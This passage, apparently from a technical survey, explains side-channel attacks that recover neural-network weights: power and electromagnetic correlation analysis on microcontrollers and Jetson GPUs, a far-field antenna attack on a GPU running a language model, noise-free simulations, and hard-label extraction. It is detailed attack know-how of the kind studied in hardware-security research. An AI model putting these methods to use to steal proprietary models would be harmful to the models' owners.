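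$$z_{i+1} = z_i + w_i x_i$$

The attacker knows the input $x_i$ in every run. If they have already recovered the earlier weights, they can also calculate the previous partial sum $z_i$, so $w_i$ is the only unknown. Correlation power analysis then works as it does on AES, with the partial sum in place of the table output. For each guess of $w_i$, the attacker calculates $z_{i+1}$ in every run and predicts the signal from its Hamming weight or its Hamming distance to $z_i$. The guess with the highest correlation also gives the new partial sum, which the attacker needs to recover the next weight. A wrong weight makes the later predictions less accurate, so errors can accumulate.

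For 16-bit weights, researchers usually search only from −5 to 5, where most weights of trained image networks lie. That range still contains 35,330 values, compared with 256 for an 8-bit weight.

### Why the first weight is ambiguous

Some weights are hard to tell apart, especially the first in each sum, because doubling a whole number doesn't change how many ones it has in binary. For example, suppose a neuron's weights are whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the first two, unknown to the attacker, are 3 and 9. The attacker runs the network three times, with 3, 5 and 7 as the first input. In this simplified example, the measurements have no noise and show exactly how many ones each partial sum contains.

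| First input | Sum if the weight is 3 | Ones | Sum if the weight is 6 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 = 1001 | 2 | 18 = 10010 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 = 1111 | 4 | 30 = 11110 | 4 |
| 7 | 21 = 10101 | 3 | 42 = 101010 | 3 |

The measurements show 2, 4 and 3 ones, which fits both guesses. They also fit 12, but none of the other 13 values. The Hamming distance doesn't help, because the register starts at zero, so the number of bits that flip equals the number of ones.

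The attacker therefore keeps all three guesses and tests each one with every possible second weight, 48 combinations in all. Suppose the second inputs in the three runs are 2, 1 and 3. With the true weights, the second partial sums are 9 + 18 = 27, 15 + 9 = 24 and 21 + 27 = 48. In binary, these are 11011, 11000 and 110000, with 4, 2 and 2 ones. Of the 48 combinations, only the pair 3 and 9 gives these counts. With 6 and 9, for instance, the sums would be 36, 39 and 69, which have 2, 4 and 3 ones.

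This works because doubling the second weight, 9, would give 18, which is outside the permitted range. Otherwise, the weights 6 and 18 would also fit, since they double every sum and so produce the same counts. If the second weight had been 5, the attacker could not have told 3 and 5 from 6 and 10, and would have had to continue to a third weight.

Real networks often contain at least one weight that can't be doubled, because developers who convert trained weights to 8-bit whole numbers commonly scale a whole table of weights so that the largest one takes an extreme value. Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken* that an attacker who knows about this scaling has some information about the weights before measuring anything.

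Floating-point numbers have a similar ambiguity. The usual 32-bit format stores a number as a sign, an 8-bit exponent and a 23-bit fraction. The number 3 is 1.5 × 2<sup>1</sup> and 6 is 1.5 × 2<sup>2</sup>, so they differ only in the exponent. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, which gives 128 (10000000) for 3 and 129 (10000001) for 6, so the Hamming weights differ by one. But a difference that is the same in every trace doesn't affect a correlation, so only the traces in which it changes help the attacker tell 3 from 6.

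Qaiss and colleagues measured how rarely that happens. They compared the products of the correct first weight with those of the strongest rival with the same fraction but a different exponent. In at least 98% of cases, the number of ones in the two products differed by at most one. Their noise-free simulation could still find the right weight, but they expect doing so to be extremely difficult with realistic noise.

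This problem is less severe for later weights because the previous sum is no longer zero, so doubling the new product changes the total irregularly. For the first weight, *Kraken* recommends guessing the first two weights together, as in the example above.

### Weights from a microcontroller

Batina and colleagues were the first to recover weights by measuring ordinary embedded chips, the same two microcontrollers whose traces showed the neurons one by one. These chips write each product to memory before adding it to the total, so the attacker can target the product without knowing the neuron's earlier weights. The wires that carry data to memory reset to zero before every instruction, so the signal follows the Hamming weight of the data, which is the number of 1 bits it contains.

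The 8-bit chip has to split each 32-bit product into four bytes, which the team attacked separately using the same traces. The first two bytes matter most because they contain the sign, the exponent and the leading part of the fraction. To limit guesses, the team assumed weights lie between −5 and 5 and tested them in steps of 0.01, which gives about 1,000 candidates. In Batina and colleagues' later summary of the work, the correct weight stands out after about 200 traces.

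In one apparent failure, the true weight was 0.89 but the attack returned 0.890625, an error too small to matter much to the network.

The team also repeated the attack layer by layer on two complete small networks running on the 32-bit chip. One had layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons and sorted side-channel measurements into nine classes. The recovered version classified 60.87% of the test data correctly, compared with 60.90% for the original. The other network had three convolutional layers and sorted photographs into ten categories. Its recovered version was 78.11% accurate, compared with 78.47% for the original.

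### All 32 bits of one weight

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered the exact value of the first weight of a small network on an Arm microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz. They used a template attack, which compares the target's traces to traces recorded earlier with known weights.

The team recorded 50,000 profiling traces, using 500 sets of random weights. It modeled the average signal at five moments in the trace for each possible number of ones in the product. Some numbers of ones were rare, but the signal changed almost in a straight line with the number of ones, so the team could extend the line to estimate the missing averages.

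The range from −2 to 2 contains more than two billion 32-bit floating-point values, too many to test one by one against hundreds of traces. Fillo and colleagues narrowed the search in three stages:

- They tested 40,001 values in steps of 0.0001, predicting only the first 17 bits of each product, and kept the six best.
- They searched around each of the six in steps of one millionth, predicting 23 bits, and kept the best result.
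- They tested 22,550 exact values, predicting all 32 bits. These were the nearest neighbours of the best result, the same numbers multiplied or divided by powers of two, and the negatives of all of these.

The third stage includes the powers of two because of the ambiguity described above. The true weight was 1.43, and the six values left after the first stage were close to 1.43, its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth, and −1.43. Neighbouring values were much easier to rule out than these power-of-two multiples. In one series of traces, all 1,024 nearest neighbours scored below the true weight after seven traces, but the last of the power-of-two multiples did so only after 446.

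That series was harder than average. In 100 trials with randomly selected traces, the attack found the exact weight 99 times using 171 traces, and every time using 263 or more. The result is for a single weight in the easiest position, where the attacker chooses the input directly. The team also used the same board for profiling and for the attack, so the experiment doesn't show how well the templates work on a second device.

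### FPGA accelerators

An FPGA can run many multipliers in parallel, so several weights affect the signal at once. Most early attacks dealt with simple cases. Dubey et al., Regazzoni et al., and Yli-Mäyry et al. attacked binary networks, in which each weight has only two possible values. Yoshida et al. and Li et al. recovered 8-bit weights, but from designs running at only 25 MHz.

Gongye and colleagues attacked a commercial accelerator that runs at 320 MHz and has an encrypted circuit design. According to Horváth and colleagues, Gongye's team worked out the hardware architecture and the network's layers before recovering 8-bit weights.

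### Finding the partial sums in a graphics processor

A graphics processor runs hundreds or thousands of threads, which are small streams of instructions that each calculate part of the result. A given thread may run at a different moment each time the computation is repeated. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, whose graphics processors have 128 and 1,024 general-purpose cores.

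The team first had to find out how Nvidia's TensorRT software calculates the sums. They didn't have the source code, so they translated the compiled program into assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. The program prepares 64 registers to hold running totals, multiplies and adds in a loop, then adds the biases and applies ReLU.

The instructions in the loop determine how many weights an attacker has to guess at once. For 16-bit weights, each instruction performs two multiplications and additions, one in each half of a 32-bit register. Each half depends on only one new weight, so the attacker can guess one weight at a time using random inputs. For 8-bit weights, a single instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to the total. Guessing four weights together would mean testing about 4.3 billion combinations, so the team set three of the four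 inputs to zero, which removes their products from the sum.

Next, the team used a profiling device to find where and when each weight leaks. They used Welch's t-test to compare traces in which a weight stayed constant with traces in which it changed at random. About 30,000 traces were enough to detect leakage from the first weight of a kernel. After removing the heatsinks and cooling the boards with a fan, the team used the same test to compare probe positions.

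On the Jetson Nano, the team placed its probe between two capacitors in the power-supply circuit. Some positions on the chip's surface also worked, but the capacitors were easier to find. On the Orin Nano, the same probe picked up nothing useful on the chip, so the team placed it among three nearby capacitors. The team later found signals on the chip's surface with a probe made for higher frequencies.

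The traces still didn't line up, because the processor's clock was unstable. A method called elastic alignment adjusts the timing throughout a trace, but it also weakened the leakage. The team therefore used it only to find the short section containing the weight, then went back to the original traces and shifted them so that this section lined up for the attack.

### What BarraCUDA recovered

Recording the traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and aligning them took another day or two. Computing each weight then took about five minutes for 8-bit weights and six for 16-bit weights. The team wrote its own program to calculate the correlations on a graphics card, and this program was typically ten times faster than an existing one for ordinary processors.

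The paper lists 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers of EfficientNet on the Jetson Nano. A single value needed up to 20 million traces. Calculating each value takes six minutes, so one machine would need about 40 days for all of them, though the work is easy to divide. On the Orin Nano, the paper lists 316 weights from the first layer, which needed 300,000 traces each on average and no more than 3 million.

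Both leakage models worked on these processors. The team also recovered a 16-bit bias from the Hamming distance between the register's values before and after the program adds the bias to the finished sum. This took about 5 million traces.

Larger workloads did not protect the weights much. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images at a time instead of one, the number of threads in the first layer rose from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough. The processor can run only a limited number of threads at once, so most of the extra threads just made the calculation longer.

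The attack also worked on a fully connected layer with 512 neurons and 784 inputs, again with about 300,000 traces. Because every neuron in such a layer receives the same inputs, an attacker can set most inputs to zero and reuse the resulting traces for all 512 neurons.

Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *BarraCUDA*, described two conditions that made the recovery easier. The network had random weights instead of trained ones, and the team attacked each weight using the true values of the earlier weights instead of the recovered values, so mistakes could not accumulate. Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack under the same conditions, with noise matched to the original measurements, and recovered the exact values of 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's. They describe this as consistent with the *BarraCUDA* results.

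In deeper layers with 8-bit weights, an attacker can't set the inputs to zero directly, because they are the outputs of earlier layers. The team suggests collecting many more traces and keeping only those in which ReLU happens to produce zeros in the right places, but did not demonstrate this.

### A leakage model for a group of threads

*BarraCUDA* targeted the processor's general-purpose cores. Large networks mostly use Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers with a single instruction. These are much faster, but they do more calculations at once, so the signal of one weight is harder to isolate. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked these circuits on the Orin Nano by predicting the combined signal of several calculations.

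Nvidia's processors execute threads in groups of 32, called warps. The threads in a warp normally carry out the same instruction at about the same time. *BarraCUDA* predicted the signal of only one thread and treated the rest as noise. But in a neural network, many of the other threads use the same weight with different inputs, so an attacker who knows the inputs can predict their signals too.

In the *Kraken* experiment, one Tensor Core instruction combined each set of weights with 16 sets of inputs and wrote 16 new sums to registers. The leakage model adds up their Hamming distances:

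$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \text{HD}\left(s_{\text{old}}^{(i)},\, s_{\text{new}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{old}}^{(i)}$ and $s_{\text{new}}^{(i)}$ are the values in the $i$-th register before and after the instruction. Suppose there are only three registers, all starting at zero, and the inputs are 1, 2 and 5. If the weight is 3, the new sums are 3, 6 and 15, or 11, 110 and 1111 in binary. The model predicts 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 flipped bits. If the weight is 5, the sums are 5, 10 and 25, and the prediction is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

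Predicting all the registers together gives the attacker a stronger signal than predicting just one. If the signals of 16 registers vary independently and by the same amount, a perfect prediction for one register has a correlation of only 1/√16 = 0.25 with their total, compared with 1 for a perfect prediction of all 16. Noise from the rest of the chip lowers both correlations, but the one for all 16 registers remains much higher.

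### 288 weights from Tensor Cores

To decide where to place the probe, the team photographed the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon. The image showed 16 streaming multiprocessors, the processor's main building blocks, and eight of them are active on this model. The team looked for signals near the registers inside these blocks. They averaged the readings over three to five clock cycles because warps don't always run in exactly the same cycle.

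The target was a small network with two convolutional layers. The first had 32 kernels of 3 by 3 eight-bit weights, and the team recovered all 288. Each result depended on four weights, so the team again set three of the four inputs to zero. All the active multiprocessors leaked information, but some revealed only part of the weights.

*Kraken* gives two different averages for the number of traces needed, 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and doesn't explain the difference. It compares its result with the "millions" of traces required in *BarraCUDA*, but *BarraCUDA* needed an average of 300,000 for an 8-bit weight on the same board. If the lower *Kraken* figure is right, the new model reduced the number to a third. If the higher one is right, the number stayed the same, although the target was harder, with more parallel work and a clock speed of 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

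| Target | Clock speed | Weight format | Traces needed per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers (Batina and colleagues) | 20 and 84 MHz | 32-bit | about 200 |
| Microcontroller (Fillo and colleagues) | 7 MHz | 32-bit | 171 for 99% success |
| Jetson Nano (*BarraCUDA*) | 920 MHz | 16-bit | up to 20 million |
| Jetson Orin Nano (*BarraCUDA*) | 625 MHz | 8-bit | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
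| Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores (*Kraken*) | 920 MHz | 8-bit | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |

### Combining several uses of one weight

The summed model covers the calculations at one moment, but a convolutional layer also uses the same weight at other moments. In the *Kraken* experiment, each active multiprocessor ran four warps that used all the weights with different inputs, so every trace contained several separate readings for each weight.

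To combine two of them, the attacker takes the readings $t_x$ and $t_y$ from the two moments, adds them and squares the result:

$$t_c = (t_x + t_y)^2$$

The attacker then adds the two predictions and correlates their sum with $t_c$ across all the traces. Researchers had developed this kind of combination to break masking, which splits a secret into random parts that the chip handles at different moments. The attacker uses it here to reduce the number of traces needed, although nothing is masked. The team tried different ways of combining the readings and chose the square because it worked best.

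When readings from three moments were combined, the correct value of the eighth weight in the first kernel ranked first after just over 10,000 traces. The paper gives no average for the whole layer. The number of useful moments depends on the probe's position, since only some leak strongly at any one place. The team considers a good position more important than combining readings.

### From one metre away, through glass

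All these attacks require a probe close to the chip. On a desktop graphics card, an attacker would have to remove the heatsink, which could make the card overheat and shut down. Horvath and colleagues therefore tested whether an antenna could pick up information about weights from a distance. They used an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 running the language model Llama 3.2 1B.

The card's processor ran at 2,565 MHz, and its clock signal radiates at that frequency. The strength of this signal varies slightly with the data, as in an AM radio broadcast:

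$$s(t) = A(t)\cos(2\pi f t + \phi)$$

The carrier wave has frequency $f$ and phase $\phi$, and its changing strength, $A(t)$, contains the information. The team used a software-defined radio, a computer-controlled receiver, to remove the carrier and record only $A(t)$. This required 4 million samples a second, about one for every 640 clock cycles. Recording the full signal would have required a far more expensive oscilloscope.

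The team describes this as a far-field attack. A common rule places the start of the far field at a distance of

$$R = \frac{2D^2}{\lambda}$$

where $D$ is the size of the radiating object and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The chip is 2.5 centimetres across and the wavelength is about 12 centimetres, so the far field would begin about 1 centimetre away. However, the team notes that other parts of the card may also radiate. If the source were 25 centimetres long, the boundary would be about 1 metre away. The measurements show that the signal reaches the antenna, whichever region it is in.

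The team first checked for leakage with the antenna 25 centimetres from the chip and no glass in between. It used the same t-test to compare a constant weight with a random one, and found a clear difference after 300,000 traces.

During the attack, the antenna was 100 centimetres from the chip, behind glass. The team recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 chosen inputs, 2 million in total, and averaged the traces for each input. It targeted one weight in each of the query, key and value tables in the model's first layer. A transformer uses these tables to compute how the words in a text relate to one another.

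Each sum the card stores in a register contains eight products and so depends on eight weights. The team assumed the attacker already knew seven of them and ranked the 5,106 possible values of the eighth by correlation. The true weight ranked first in the query table, fifth in the key table and twelfth in the value table.

A random ranking would put a true weight in the top twelve only about once in 425 attempts, so the traces very probably contained information about these weights. But an attacker who chose the top candidate each time would have recovered only one of the three. The paper presents these weights as examples and doesn't report how often the attack works across a whole table. One million traces taken at 25 centimetres without glass gave better rankings than 2 million taken at the greater distance.

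The assumption that the attacker knows the seven other weights is a more serious limitation. Without them, the attacker would also have to guess the sum of their products, a 32-bit number, which makes about 22 trillion combinations for every weight. Even this search works only if the seven other inputs stay constant while the eighth varies. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker can choose the words but can't change individual numbers in the list.

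The team suggests attacking the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores instead, but doesn't know exactly how these circuits add up the products. It concludes that leakage is observable at a distance, "although exploiting it is not yet practical".

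## Can a whole trained network be copied this way?

Batina and colleagues copied two small networks from slow microcontrollers, but most other attacks have recovered only one or two layers, or even a single weight. According to Qaiss and colleagues, nobody has extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device.

One possible explanation is poor measurements, which better equipment would fix. Qaiss's team tested this by simulating an attacker with noise-free measurements.

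### An attacker with perfect measurements

The simulation starts with a network whose weights the team knows. A program runs the network on many images, calculates every partial sum and applies a leakage model. Each resulting trace contains one exact number per weight, such as the number of bits that flip when the chip updates the sum. A second program attacks these traces with correlation power analysis, without using the true weights. It estimates every weight in the network one at a time, layer by layer, and has to rely on its own earlier estimates.

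The simulated attacker has perfectly aligned traces, knows the architecture, and does not have to recover the settings of the normalisation steps, which rescale the values between layers. If this attacker fails, a better probe or a faster oscilloscope would not help.

However, a real attacker could do better than the main simulation in one respect, by combining several readings of each weight from each trace, as in *Kraken*. The simulation takes only one, but in the first layer of the main test network, the chip uses each weight at 1,024 positions in the image.

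That test network has six convolutional and two fully connected layers, with about 550,000 weights. It sorts small photographs into ten categories with 84.45% accuracy. Even 150,000 traces did not produce an exact copy of the network, whereas fewer than ten noise-free traces are enough to recover an AES key. The attack recovered the first layer exactly with relatively few traces, but errors remained in several deeper layers.

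### Rounding hides small differences

Without noise, the attack can choose a wrong weight only if that weight fits every trace as well as the true one. In AES, the substitution table makes it very unlikely that a wrong key guess will fit this well. But in a network, a small change in a weight changes the sum only slightly, and rounding can remove the difference.

A 16-bit floating-point number holds about three significant decimal digits. Suppose a chip rounds every result to exactly three digits, and the attacker wants to know whether a weight is 1.23 or 1.24.

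| Earlier sum | Input | New sum if the weight is 1.23 | New sum if the weight is 1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.369, rounded to 5.37 | 5.372, rounded to 5.37 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.46 | 7.48 |
| 85 | 2 | 87.46, rounded to 87.5 | 87.48, rounded to 87.5 |

When the earlier sum is 5 and the input is 0.3, both weights produce 5.37. The chip handles the same bits in both cases, so no measurement can distinguish the two weights. Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision. The attacker needs other inputs that give different sums, and these become rarer as the earlier sum grows. If a 16-bit sum is more than 4,096 times as large as the next product, adding the product doesn't change the sum.

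Rounding can also cause a collision in the multiplication itself. With an input of 0.21, the weights 9.87 and 9.88 both give 2.07, whereas 1.23 and 1.24 give 0.258 and 0.260. The weights in each pair differ by 0.01, but that is a smaller fraction of the larger weights.

In the test network, a weight and its closest competing value gave the same product for about a quarter of the inputs on average. For the second weight in a sum, about half of the new partial sums were the same. This share approached 100% for weights late in a long sum, because the total tends to grow as the chip adds more products. A neuron in the first fully connected layer adds 2,048 products. The attacker sees only how many bits flip, and that number may be the same even when two sums differ.

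### Less variety in deeper layers

An image network also discards detail until only a category is left, whereas AES scrambles its data until it looks random. ReLU turns every negative total into zero, and in the deeper layers many inputs take only a few different values. This matters because correlation requires values that vary between traces. If a weight's input is zero in every trace, the product is always zero and the traces contain no information about the weight.

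Many earlier experiments used random weights and random inputs, as is usual for ciphers, whose keys are random. To see what difference the weights make, the team attacked three networks with the same architecture, using 10,000 traces of random inputs for each. For the first, it chose weights at random between −5 and 5, as *BarraCUDA* had done. The values grew from layer to layer and, from the fourth convolutional layer on, exceeded the largest number a 16-bit format can hold. The second had the small random weights that a network normally has before training, and its values shrank towards zero. In both networks, the values in the deeper layers varied so little that every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer on. The third network was trained, and the attack got much further with it.

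Random inputs make a trained network look harder to copy than it is. Images of random pixels led to more errors than photographs did in nearly every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The team suspects this is because photographs produce more varied values in the deeper layers. An attacker therefore needs many pictures like those the network was trained on, though they don't need labels. The simulation used five million.

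### A working copy needs fewer traces

An attacker rarely needs to recover every bit of every weight. In simulation, the attack needed about 5,000 traces to produce a copy of the eight-layer network that was as accurate as the original, when the traces revealed Hamming distances. It needed about 20,000 when they revealed Hamming weights, because more candidate values gave identical readings.

More traces did not always help. Accuracy dropped sharply with 6,000 and 7,000 traces because the attack had reversed the signs of all the weights leading to one of the ten categories. The last layer's inputs come from ReLU, so they are never negative. Reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights then reverses the sign of every partial sum, which changes only the sign bit in floating-point format. The number of ones in each nonzero sum changes by one, always in the same direction, which does not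 affect the correlation. The change normally cancels out in Hamming distances. An attacker with a few labelled pictures can spot the category that the copy always gets wrong and reverse the signs of its weights.

Adversarial examples made on a copy built from 5,000 traces fooled the original network about as often as examples made with the original's exact weights, and more often than examples made on a separately trained substitute.

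### How far errors spread

These results seem to contradict the 2024 survey by Horváth and colleagues, who warned that even slight errors in the weights can ruin a copy. They added random errors to trained networks and measured the correlation between the original and altered weights. MobileNet, a compact image network, needed a correlation above 99.94% to keep its accuracy above 77.8%, but the best existing attacks achieved 99.75%.

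The survey also argued that errors accumulate across layers. Each value in MobileNet's second layer depends on 27 kernels in the first. If their errors are independent, the combined error has 27 times the variance of a single kernel's error, and so about five times the standard deviation. The next layer adds more error.

Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the survey's four authors, tracked the errors their attack made and found that many disappear. If the correct total is −3 and the copy calculates −2.9, ReLU turns both into zero. Rounding removes other errors. When the team changed one weight in a sum of 576 products by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the partial sums matched the originals again within a few further additions. Convolutions spread errors, while ReLU and the normalisation steps reduced them.

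Because small errors in a network disappear, later weights still fit well after one, so the attacker gets no warning of the mistake. By contrast, in Kocher's timing attack on RSA, later guesses stopped fitting after a mistake, so the attacker could go back and correct it.

The two studies mostly agree once the size of the errors is taken into account. Rounding mainly causes a weight to be mistaken for a neighbouring value, and neighbouring 16-bit numbers normally differ by at most 0.1%. If every weight in a copied network were wrong by that much, the copy's correlation with the original would still be above 99.9999%, which is more than MobileNet needs. Noisy measurements can cause much larger errors, and the survey's warning still applies to those.

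Both studies found deeper networks harder to copy, though the survey also found an exception. DenseNet-121, with 121 layers, stayed above 80% accuracy at a correlation of 99.7%, while MobileNet, with 27 layers, needed 99.95% to do the same.

### Deeper networks

The team next attacked VGG-11 and ResNet-18, two common image networks. The attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces because many of the deeper inputs were zero too often. The team then let the attacker choose, for each weight in a convolutional layer, the image position where that weight's inputs took the largest number of different values. With this change, about 20,000 traces were enough to produce a copy as accurate as the original.

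Nearly all the layers of these networks receive only non-negative inputs, so the attack might recover any of their kernels with the signs reversed. It corrected this by checking the correlations in the next layer, which are much lower when a kernel's signs are reversed.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
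| Main test network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000, for equal accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000, for equal accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

For ResNet-18, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the attack failed in the second-to-last layer. The attempt took about 2,400 GPU hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, which suggests that depth matters more than size. Qaiss and colleagues say the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed more than 300,000, yet 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network. Either the growth slows or errors in the last layers do little harm. Some evidence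 supports the second explanation, because many of the weights the attack got wrong near the end had inputs that were always zero.

### Adding realistic noise

The team then added random noise to the traces of the eight-layer network, with a standard deviation σ measured on a scale where one flipped bit counts as 1. With σ = 4, a working copy required about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000, and with σ = 8 about 400,000. With σ = 16, about 800,000 were not enough.

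On the same scale, the noise on the smartcards that Messerges and colleagues measured in 1999 was slightly above 1. Qaiss's team estimated 850 for *BarraCUDA*. The team couldn't read this number from the published data, so it simulated the original experiment with 12.24 million traces at different noise levels. At σ = 850, the simulated attack succeeded about as often as the real one.

The team repeated the simulation without the advantages of the original experiment, using a trained EfficientNet, ordinary pictures and only the weights the attack had itself recovered. At the same noise level and with the same number of traces, the share of weights the attack recovered exactly fell from 86% to 33.9% in the first layer and from 76% to 1.74% in the second. In the eight-layer network, it recovered 38.3% of the first layer. So at realistic noise, recovering even the first layer takes more than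 ten million traces. Several conditions changed at once, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

The noise estimate comes from a single set of measurements and is not a fixed property of graphics processors. It includes the activity of other threads, and the leakage model in *Kraken* uses some of that activity as signal.

Networks that use whole numbers may be easier to copy because a chip can add whole numbers without rounding, but Qaiss's team did not test such networks. Horváth and colleagues expect 8-bit floating-point formats to help attackers too, since each weight has fewer possible values.

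### Finishing a partial copy

An attacker who can recover only the first few layers can keep them and train the rest. The attacker can tell where to stop from the correlations, because the best candidate's lead over the others shrinks sharply at the layer where the attack fails.

Qaiss and colleagues tried this with all three image networks. They kept the recovered layers, gave the remaining ones new starting weights and trained the network on labelled photographs until it came within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer photographs they needed. Adversarial examples made on these copies also fooled the original more often.

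This could help a thief who has few labelled examples, such as medical scans. But the recovered layers came from simulations without noise. At the noise level estimated for *BarraCUDA*, the attacker wouldn't have even one correct layer to start from.

### Measuring which neurons are active

Traces can also help with mathematical methods that calculate a network's weights from its answers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, describes a method that uses only the label the network gives each input, such as "dog" or "car".

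These methods search for inputs at which a neuron's total is exactly zero, the point where ReLU switches between passing the total on and blocking it. Each of these inputs gives the attacker an equation. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, the weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. Its total is zero for the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 3), among others. An attacker who has found these two points can set the first weight to 1, call the other weight $a$ and the bias $b$, and write

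$$1 + a + b = 0, \qquad 2 + 3a + b = 0$$

The solution is $a = -0.5$ and $b = -0.5$. All three numbers are half the true values, but doubling the weights that lead out of a ReLU neuron makes up for halving everything that leads into it, so the network gives the same answers. The attacker still has to determine only the sign.

The purely mathematical method also has trouble with depth, though for a different reason. In a deep network, switching points are hard to find from the answers alone. Ito, Miura and Todo found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that some neurons almost never switch, and that the number of queries needed to observe one switching grows exponentially with depth. A neuron that is always active can block the whole attack, because the next layer depends on its weights. The researchers propose recovering such neurons through their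 effect on the next layer.

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) uses electromagnetic emissions to observe the switching directly. The target was a microcontroller whose software calculates ReLU in constant time. The software turns the sign of the total into a mask of all ones or all zeros, much as cryptographic libraries do for a conditional swap, and the two masks give different signals. A standard clustering program sorted the team's 10,000 traces into two groups, so the attack needed no profiling device.

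To find a switching point, the attacker starts with one input for which the neuron is active and one for which it is not. They test the input halfway between the two, use it to replace whichever one gave the same result, and repeat. After about 40 comparisons, the two inputs are almost identical and the switching point lies between them. The attacker collects enough of these points to solve for the neuron's weights, then does the same for the other neurons, layer by layer.

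The team reports results for two networks trained on the same kind of photographs. A copy of a fully connected network with 1.7 million weights and biases gave the same answer as the original for 93.2% of test pictures. A copy of a shortened MobileNet with 5,234 weights and biases matched its original on 88.4%, while a substitute trained only on the labels of the same queries matched it on 21.1%. Most of the copies' errors came from the last layer, which has no ReLU and so no switching points. When the team combined the recovered layers of the MobileNet with its true last layer, agreement rose to 99.56%.

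However, these results assume that the attacker can always tell whether a neuron is active. In measurements on 12 neurons, a single trace was enough to tell correctly 85.9% of the time. At that accuracy, all 40 comparisons would be correct for only about 0.2% of the switching points. A majority vote over 13 traces could raise the accuracy of each comparison to 99.9%, and 96.1% of the points would then be correct. This would require about 5 million traces for the small network and 870 million for the large one. The attacker would still have to deal with the remaining wrong points, and Coqueret and colleagues suggest ways to do this but didn't test them.

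Errors also accumulated, as the 2024 survey predicted. In the small network, the largest error in any weight grew from about two millionths in the first layer to about 0.05 in the last layer before the output. The chip used 32-bit numbers, and it is unknown how shorter formats would affect this method. Graphics processors would be harder to attack because they process many neurons at once, so the attacker would have to separate the neurons' signals.

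*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) also combines equations with training, but without a side channel. It recovers part of a network mathematically and trains the rest on labels produced by the original. Copies of two photo classifiers agreed with the originals 56% and 58% of the time, even though the first stage used information a real attacker wouldn't have, including the true weights of earlier layers. The paper also stresses that two networks can give the same answers with different weights, so agreement alone doesn't prove an attack has recovered the weights.

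### From image networks to language models

Qaiss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to work on large language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 transformer layers and Google's PaLM has 118, compared with 21 layers in ResNet-18. At the price per weight of the ResNet-18 attempt, copying a model with a billion weights would also cost about $450,000 in computing, and copying GPT-3, with 175 billion, about $80 million. These cost estimates assume that 200,000 noise-free traces are enough, which they weren't for ResNet-18.

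The simulation didn't include a language model, where its two main obstacles may be less serious. The simulation rounded every partial sum to 16 bits. The language model that Horvath and colleagues attacked in *Kraken* used 32-bit sums, so rounding should cause fewer collisions. A language model also selects from tens of thousands of tokens or more, rather than ten categories, so its deeper layers may keep more variety. Nobody has measured either effect.

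Other differences make the attacker's task harder. An attacker can choose the words of a prompt but not the individual numbers that represent them. Coqueret and colleagues' method needs neurons that clearly switch between states, but many language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

The simulation also assumes that the attacker starts with no weights and has to work through the layers in order. But an attacker targeting a company's adapter for a published model already has the original weights and can use them to estimate the inputs of every layer, including the deepest. This would avoid much of the work that made ResNet-18 so hard to copy, but no published experiment has tested such an attack.

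## How exposed are neural networks that run in the cloud?

Most of the attacks described so far need a probe, a sensor or an antenna near the chip. A cloud customer can't put one there, because the machine is in a distant data centre. Two kinds of attacker can still take measurements. One is another customer whose programs run on the victim's machine, and who has to measure everything with software. The other is an insider, such as a technician or the company that operates the data centre, who can open the machine. The survey *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction: attackers in a cloud need no physical presence unless the provider itself is malicious.

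Customers who share a machine can also spy on each other through its caches or the delays when a graphics processor switches between users, as Mohammadi and colleagues describe. These attacks exploit shared memory and processor time and don't measure a physical effect.

### Processors that report their own energy use

Intel's processors have had energy counters since the Sandy Bridge generation of 2011. The feature, called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), gives separate figures for the whole chip, its cores and the attached memory, so that software can manage power. For years, Linux let any program read the counters.

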